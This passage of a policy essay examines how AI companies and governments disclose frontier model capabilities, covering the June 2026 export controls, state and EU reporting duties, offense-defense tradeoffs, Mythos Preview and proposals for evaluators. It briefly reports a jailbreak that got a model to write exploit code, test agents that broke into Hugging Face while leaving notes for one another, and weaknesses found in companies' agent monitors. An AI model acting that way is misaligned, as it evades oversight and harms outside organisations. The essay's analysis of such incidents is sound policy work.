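None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepts that officials may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Perry made a similar distinction for stealth aircraft in 1980. Knowing how long the government may keep a model or who may use it wouldn't help a developer cheat on a test. The names of the trusted partners are more sensitive, because a thief could learn from them which organisations have access to a powerful unreleased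 model. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still evolving, but they could publish a dated copy of each version.

Smaller developers complain that the secrecy puts them at a disadvantage, since a company that has read the rules can plan its releases around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the text published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan also describes a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". Excluding open-weight models could also help their developers, who will face fewer regulatory obstacles. But the exclusion is harder to defend as a security measure, since Washington is worried about open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

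A company would also struggle to contest a label. The threshold is classified, the order provides no appeal, and its last section says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The company could argue with officials privately or refuse to take part.

The order also does not require reports to Congress, although Congress receives them about the Pentagon's secret weapons. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from legislators or the public. "Choosing" is too strong for a formally voluntary scheme, but events in June had already shown that the government could stop a release by other means.

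### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, a government directive imposed export controls on both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that Anthropic would need a licence to provide the models outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The rule covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

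The public saw very little of the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

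People have given several explanations for the government's response:

- An administration official told Axios that the jailbreak had alarmed the government.
- The same official said that the government had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. On this account the model's strength mattered more than the particular jailbreak.
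- Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users*, reports that Amazon's chief executive had discussed the issue with officials and raised wider concerns about frontier models, not just Anthropic's.
- Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding.
- Critics could suspect a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Protect Democracy accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology.

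The jailbreak alone looks like a weak reason to act. Anthropic later tested the exploit on eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the test. But officials may not have known on 12 June that other models could do the same, and a government that has just heard that a powerful hacking tool is unlocked might reasonably act before checking.

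The way access returned does not settle the matter either. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. That fits the jailbreak explanation. But the official had predicted that the government's systems could be ready within a few weeks, and they may have been ready by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

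When Anthropic announced the model's return, it promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on hackers before publication. It also promised computing power for tests and research. The dispute therefore left officials with more information about Anthropic's models, while the public still had only the two sides' accounts of what had happened.

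The company, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, also proposed a common way to score jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. Officials could have published such scores with the directive, giving outsiders a specific judgement to dispute without revealing the technique.

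The controls also affect what "voluntary" means in the executive order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, which disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used a separate power to require a licence. DW reports that OpenAI, too, received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company may legally refuse such a request, but by the official's account Anthropic refused one in June, and it then lost the use of its two newest models for almost three weeks.

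### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

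| Law | What officials receive | When they receive it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | None of the summaries. The company must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it is released |
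| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Similar risk summaries and incident reports, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 2027, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice of a model above the threshold, then a safety framework, a detailed model report and reports of serious incidents, all sent to the European Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, the model report normally by release, and incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety documents where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk |

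SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use, but quarterly summaries are infrequent compared with the pace of model development. The six weeks of internal use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could all have fallen between two summaries. Companies also summarise their own assessments, so a summary will omit any capability that the company's tests missed. California's public records law does not cover the summaries, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request.

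Companies may redact trade secrets and security information from the documents SB 53 makes them publish. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A prosecutor might use this rule against a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", which is literally true but leaves out how close the figure was. The good-faith exception would make such a case hard to win.

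The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

The EU's two-week notice could alert officials to a large model months before its release, because a company can often tell from its training plans that the model will cross the threshold. However, the notice shows how much computing went into the model, not what it can do. The Act is also weaker on internal use, since its preamble suggests that the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that only does research. Regulators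 could reply that a model that writes the code or training data for a commercial product is essential to that product.

### Demands after an incident

By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. Some details came out slowly. Nolan reports that at a security conference that month, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another.

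State law might not have required a report of a break-in like this. SB 53 counts a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only when a catastrophic risk has materialized, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An attack on another company that hurts nobody could fall outside all of these categories. The EU's code is broader. Its list of serious incidents includes major cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

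Where no reporting duty applies, officials have to ask companies for information. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has done so by letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can ignore a letter from a single member of Congress, although it may not want the publicity. A committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel an answer. The FTC, by contrast, can order a company to produce documents or answer questions in writing, and can ask a court to enforce the order.

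The FTC mainly polices unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. It is well placed to investigate whether a company told customers the truth about its safeguards, but it isn't responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. It also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so the public usually has to wait for a lawsuit, a settlement or a report. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud firms. Its staff published their report a year later, and a similar delay now would mean that the public learned about models several generations old.

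### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would give officials different views of a company's work:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, where, she argued in a statement that Nolan quotes, it "can be seen and questioned". It sets no binding federal safety standards.
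- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the regulator would have to learn about the model first. Approval at release would come too late to reveal months of internal use.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be the best placed to see unreleased models, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

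A narrower proposal, the Kill Switch Act, deals with emergencies. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a company that used one of the emergency capabilities described in the bill would have 15 days to report its use to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could fine the company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

Under all these measures, officials would learn more than the public. That may be unavoidable for software flaws that have not been fixed, but legislators could still require the regulator to publish its verdict on each model and the number of models it has examined.

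The three bills in Transformer's article would leave stronger state laws in place, including California's requirement that companies report on the risks of models they have not released. An earlier bipartisan draft, which the law firm Pillsbury described in June, would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

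## How disclosure can help others build the same capability

When an AI company tells the public what a model can do, rivals and criminals learn it too. How much this helps them depends on what the company discloses. Knowing that a model can break into web browsers helps them less than having its weights, because they would still have to build such a model themselves.

### What a rival gains from each kind of disclosure

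| What the company discloses | What a rival gains | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the capability | Confidence that the work can succeed | A method, data, computing power and skilled staff |
| A score | A target, and perhaps a sign of how fast the approach improves | The same |
| The method | Fewer dead ends | Data, computing power and staff who can apply it |
| Access to outputs | Examples for training a cheaper model | A fairly good model to start from |
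| The weights | The capability itself | Enough chips to run the model |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which writes out a long series of steps before answering, is a recent example of an existence proof. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but did not publish the details. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI's preview, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its finished model, R1, which scored 79.8% on a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1 by DeepSeek's figures.

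OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview contributed less to DeepSeek's R1 than the four months between them suggest. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, and Reuters had reported in 2023 that OpenAI was excited about a secret project on mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek may have done most of the work for R1 before the announcement.

OpenAI had also published graphs in which o1's mathematics score kept rising as the company used more computing power to train the model or to let it think. A rival deciding whether to buy chips for this kind of training could learn more from the slope of those graphs than from a single score. But companies rarely publish a score without other information, so the effect of disclosing the score alone is hard to measure.

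A published method can save a rival more time. In February 2019 OpenAI described how it had built its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had published its method for building R1, researchers at Berkeley took only days to reproduce the model's central effect on small number puzzles, for about $30. Building another R1 would have taken far more computing power.

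A rival that can use the model may not need to know how it was trained. It can send the model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a medium-sized model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the mathematics competition to 47%, while training on solutions written by R1 raised it to 72.6%. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written out by a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, and with a technique that lengthened its reasoning, the s1 model solved 17 of the competition's 30 problems, up from 8 before.

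Both models were already good before they copied anything. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge. Chinese developers apparently still think distillation is worth a lot of effort. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot check the accusation because they do not have the account records.

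Releasing a model's weights gives away more than any other disclosure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight Chinese models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely hindered its work. An attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Weights can also reveal part of the method that produced them.

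A company's model weights can be stolen even if it never publishes them. The research organisation RAND grades the security of AI companies from 1 (enough to stop amateur hackers) to 5 (enough to stop the most capable governments). AI Frontiers reported that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 described security in line with level 2. A company with that level of security might keep a capability secret from the public while a foreign government steals the model.

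### Two nuclear secrets

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, looked through Western physics journals at a university library in Voronezh. He had helped discover a natural form of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and wanted to see how others had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else about fission, because the leading Western physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

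He was right about the reason for the silence. Physicists in the United States had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. But the letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. The Soviet government ordered uranium work to resume in September 1942.

The silence about fission gave the secret away because journals had published many papers on it until 1940. An AI company that has published freely on a subject and suddenly stops takes the same risk. A company that publishes little of its research reveals less by leaving out one more topic, but the public also learns less about its other work.

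In August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released a history of the bomb project, by the physicist Henry Smyth, to help protect the project's remaining secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew that reporters would soon be questioning thousands of its scientists. The scientists could discuss only what was in the Smyth Report. It covered much of the physics and the organisation of the project but left out most of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the bomb. Perry's "new security line" for stealth aircraft served a similar purpose 35 years later.

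One test for including a fact was whether a small team in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The reasoning was that keeping such a fact secret would gain little time. An AI company could use a similar test, but its competitors have far more resources than a college laboratory, so it would have to ask what they could discover within a few months.

The Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. It identified which ways of making bomb material had worked, and a Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. A later American edition dropped a sentence about a problem with running reactors, but the Soviet translation included it, so someone had apparently compared the two American versions and noticed the cut. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Nobody can say how many months the report saved, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviets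 much more detailed information.

### Months of exposure

An announcement that helps a rival can still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more. Suppose a company builds a model that can break into hospital computers. A hostile rival would need 12 months to build its own, or 8 months if the company announced the capability. The announcement would also warn hospitals, which need 6 months to repair their systems.

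If the company stays silent, the hospitals find out when the attacks begin in month 12 and finish their repairs in month 18, so they are exposed for 6 months. If it makes an announcement at the start, the hospitals finish in month 6, two months before the rival is ready, and are never exposed.

Suppose the repairs take 18 months. If the company stays silent, the hospitals are exposed for 18 months, from month 12, when the rival has the capability, to month 30. If the company announces the capability, the rival has it by month 8, and the hospitals are exposed for 10 months, until month 18. If no defence exists, the announcement only brings the harm forward by 4 months. The company could also warn the hospitals privately, and the rival would still need 12 months as long as nobody leaked the news.

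| Time defenders need | Silence | Public announcement | Private warning to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months exposed | None | None |
| 18 months | 18 months exposed | 10 months exposed | 6 months exposed |
| No defence exists | Exposed from month 12 onwards | Exposed from month 8 onwards | Exposed from month 12 onwards |

The company may not know whether a defence exists. If every month of exposure is equally bad, an announcement prevents 6 months of exposure when there is a six-month defence and adds 4 months when there is none. Announcing is then better than silence if the chance that a defence exists is above 40%, the point at which the two effects balance (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4).

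The calculation assumes that defenders act on a warning. If the hospitals ignored the announcement until the attacks began in month 8, they would still be exposed for 6 months, and the harm would start 4 months earlier than without the announcement. The calculation also assumes that the announcement speeds up the rival. A rival that was already close, as DeepSeek may have been in 2024, would gain much less than 4 months.

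### When publication helps attackers more

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers may already know about it and the software's maker can usually write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people who discuss AI research have borrowed conclusions from computer security that may not apply.

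Their framework compares what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain only if they can use it and would not have made the discovery themselves. The attackers to worry about are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it. Defenders gain only if the research leads to a working defence that people can put in place. Many harms from AI have no such defence. If a new technique lets anyone imitate a voice on the telephone, for example, no software update can make people better at recognising their relatives' voices. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since a published design helps people build a bomb but does almost nothing to protect a city.

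Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the history of computer security. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they think relying on secrecy creates a false sense of safety and leaves in place flaws that outsiders would have found. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs recommended designing military ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything at once, and they report that security researchers generally favour telling the affected company first and the public later.

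The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hall and colleagues are mainly concerned with flaws that a system's owner can repair, while Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with research that attackers can use against other people. A model that finds software flaws raises both concerns. Nobody can recall the capability once it has spread, but people can repair the flaws it finds. Defenders would have much less to repair if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

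Shevlane and Dafoe's warning also applies more to methods and weights than to statements about what a model can do. An attacker in the Goldilocks zone needs instructions or a working tool, and a test score provides neither, though it could encourage a well-funded rival to build such a tool.

### Openness and the race between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried about competition than about criminals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that developers who share their science and code will be closer together, so the leader will find it harder to slow down for safety. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and needs six months to build and test safety controls after its model works. It can finish that work and still be first. If rivals use its published research to cut the lead to four months, it has to skip some of the safety work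 or fall behind. Close competition also discourages safety measures that make a model slower or less capable.

He had a more mixed view of openness about capabilities. He thought such openness would give society time to prepare and direct money towards safety work when the danger was real. It would also show a government when to take control of a project, which could be good or bad depending on the government. But in some models of competition it would make the race worse, since a company that learns it is behind may take more risks to catch up. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else.

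One reply is that secrecy concentrates power. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) calls this fear justified and notes that people who work on AI safety disagree about how open the field should be. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but thought more competitors would also make it harder to agree on limits.

Since 2017, the leading American companies have come to publish little of their best science, yet the race is still close. Secrecy has not given the leader the comfortable lead that Bostrom hoped would leave time for caution. It may have lengthened the lead slightly, and a few extra months could matter if safety work takes six months.

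### What is worth hiding

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. These improvements come from techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. At that rate, a rival without the last year's ideas needs about 2.8 times as much computing power to match the leader, and a rival two years behind needs 8 times as much.

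Insights are harder to protect than weights, which are a huge file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. An insight may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and it also exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights could leak. The experts they consulted thought that adversaries at every skill level could feasibly exploit people, for example by recruiting an insider or listening to careless conversations.

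Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or giving each employee access to only the parts of the work they need. The report describes five levels of protection. The lower two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Secrecy at those levels would also slow the company's own research.

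RAND does not try to decide which insights deserve this treatment. But its definition covers knowledge of how to make AI systems better, and a bare statement that a model can break into a browser contains no such knowledge. Estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, which the company redacted from METR's report, are harder to classify because they measure progress but might also suggest which research is working.

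### Mythos Preview's limited access

Anthropic combined the public announcement and the private warning from the hospital example when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It told everyone what the model could do but gave access only to defenders. Besides the launch partners, these included more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Rivals outside the partnership learned that such a model was possible and saw some of its scores, but got no outputs to train on.

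Some security experts thought the announcement was mainly advertising. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, collected other criticisms, including that the model's best-known attack on Firefox worked only with certain security features turned off.

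The security company AISLE tested eight cheaper models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, all eight identified one flaw, but only one model fully recovered the other. The models had detailed hints about where to look and what kind of flaw to look for, so this test doesn't show that they could have found the flaws without help.

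Later evidence supported Anthropic's claims about writing attacks more than its claims about finding flaws. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure the ability to write attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In the AI Security Institute's tests, it was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

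The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted 262% more serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered free use, which greatly increased how much searching people could afford, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, one of which was real but minor.

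If the sceptics are right that cheaper models could already find such flaws, attackers could have used those models too, and the announcement gave them little. Rivals' progress also suggests that the announcement gave little away. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI found that both it and Anthropic's model could complete far longer cyber tasks than its earlier trend had predicted. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before it could have learned anything from Anthropic's announcement.

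Defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The company had reported an estimated 530 serious ones to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses did better with their own code, using a model already on sale to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

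About three months later, the security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public list. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 flaws marked as fixed out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The 0.8% makes the defence look worse than it was, because people had not yet checked most of the findings and some were probably wrong. But delay also had a downside, because other people were finding the same flaws. Maintainers had repaired 18 of them before Anthropic reported them.

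By the end of September, the weights of a rival model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, were public. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported Anthropic's finding that the model had hacking skills comparable to Mythos's and weak safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling a free competitor dangerous, but Epoch AI made a similar estimate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

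Defenders therefore had roughly six months from the announcement. Large companies with their own engineers could do a lot in that time, but many volunteer projects could not, so these projects are closer to the 18-month row of the table. AISI had measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for the previous GLM model, using different tests. There is no evidence in these figures that the announcement made the Chinese developers catch up faster, though two rough measurements could easily miss a difference of a month or two.

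In October Anthropic replaced the partners' special arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. A wider group of defenders can now apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

### Old RSA keys

Sometimes a remedy exists before anyone knows of the danger. Suppose an AI company's model found a cheaper way to break old 1024-bit RSA keys, each of which requires an attacker to factorise a number of about 309 digits. If the method worked on many keys at once, attackers could find it worthwhile to break keys that were not worth the cost individually.

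Defenders would not need to know how the attack worked to replace the old keys with longer ones. American government standards required federal agencies to make this change for signatures by the end of 2013. Attackers would learn from an announcement that the work was possible, but a bank or hospital would also have a specific reason to look for old keys. Some equipment cannot use longer keys, and replacing it could take its owners much longer than a skilled attacker would need to repeat the research.

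## Proposals for what to disclose, to whom and when

In most proposals for AI disclosure, a company describes what its models can do but keeps its methods and weights to itself. The proposals differ on who should get the description, how early, and who makes sure it is complete.

### Confidential reports to officials

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early scheme of confidential reporting. Developers would give government officials details of how they train their models, including planned training runs. Officials, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of accidents and near misses. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join.

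The two kinds of information are hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so a company might not want rivals to read about it.

An executive order from President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and compulsory reporting now depends mainly on state and European law.

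The scheme relies heavily on the officials. Kolt and colleagues want them to be independent, expert, and able to keep secrets and to act, but concede that governments would need time to develop these abilities. The public would learn only what officials chose to pass on. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo speculates that a company that confided in the president might gain an ally in keeping the secret, and that the president might then regard a whistleblower as a traitor. That possibility is a reason not to treat a report to the government as a substitute for telling the public.

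### Reports to the public

In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies were relying too much on tests just before release. A model can do harm before then, since thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could sabotage the company's research. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before most staff use a model, and to publish their policies for disclosing what they find. It thinks it can make sense to delay some disclosures, as security researchers do with software flaws.

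Disclosure would also help people with no technical knowledge. If they know that a model can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened, they can be more suspicious of photographs.

PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, describes a proposal with several levels of disclosure. Under it, a company could give sensitive information about its internal models to officials, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead of publishing it.

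Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose much more. Under this proposal, chief executives would publicly promise not to train very powerful AI in secret, and reporting rules would make it hard to break that promise unnoticed. Once a company's models reached preset scores, it would publish its best internal results on all the important measures. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. The company would also publish a safety case, an evidence-based argument that its work does not endanger the public, which its staff could criticise openly without asking permission.

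He argues that without his measures, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the most powerful AI systems in the world were trustworthy. He estimates that the measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he expects China's government to find out anyway and thinks a safety case would not help it build models faster.

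That answer applies better to a government with spies than to a criminal gang without any. Giving researchers access is also riskier than publishing scores. The s1 model improved greatly after training on only 1,000 worked answers, so a few dishonest researchers could collect enough output to help a rival if the monitoring missed them. Kokotajlo says he is less sure of these measures than of the case against secrecy.

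His organisation's later *Plan A* would disclose almost everything. According to *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly under the plan. Anyone could see what any AI researcher could see, including training code, and run the same experiments. Since published methods save rivals a lot of work, this would be safe only if the agreement also stopped people from using what they learned to race ahead.

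### Evaluators who work inside the company

The companies have moved furthest towards embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that the evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They would also have a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

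At the current pace of AI development, a quarterly report could describe models the company has already replaced, so urgent warnings would matter as much as the reports.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to disprove in public reports. But Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that companies rarely make claims precise enough to test, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself published so that other people can help work out the standards.

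Apollo's approach seems workable for narrow claims. An evaluator can check "our monitor covers every agent" by looking for an agent that it misses. METR reports that testers found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, in two exercises of about three weeks each. A broad claim such as "the model is safe" is harder to check, because an evaluator who fails to disprove it may have used poor tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and about the evaluators' independence.

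In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wants it to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents.

| Proposal | What the company discloses | To whom | When | Who checks |
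|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training plans, dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards | Officials get everything, and other developers and experts get what concerns risk | Training plans in advance, risks before and after release | Officials and independent experts |
| METR | Dangerous capabilities, and the policies for handling them | The public, with some delays | After tests that come before widespread internal use | Independent experts |
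| AI Futures Project | Internal scores, a safety case and access to models | The public, with access for at least 10,000 researchers | Once models reach agreed scores | The researchers, the company's staff and the public |
| GovAI | Internal systems, documents and interviews with staff | Evaluators, who report to the public | Continuously, with reports at least quarterly | The evaluators |
| Amodei | Risk assessments and serious incidents | The public for incidents, evaluators for internal practices | At the start of training and of internal use | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |

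### Tying internal use to release

A company could follow all of these rules and still spend months using a model that the public can't use. Another group of proposals would limit that use directly. The general reason, according to Toh (2026) in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, is that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the proposal on 30 November. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

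Because a waiting period alone would not inform the public, Patel would require the company to keep the model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The company could still add filters before release, and could even make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research. Brinton would bar companies from using unreleased models in their own research, but would not make them wait after release. He thinks that under this rule companies could keep their revenue and the United States could keep its lead over China, though he admits the rule would not be enough to control the pace of AI.

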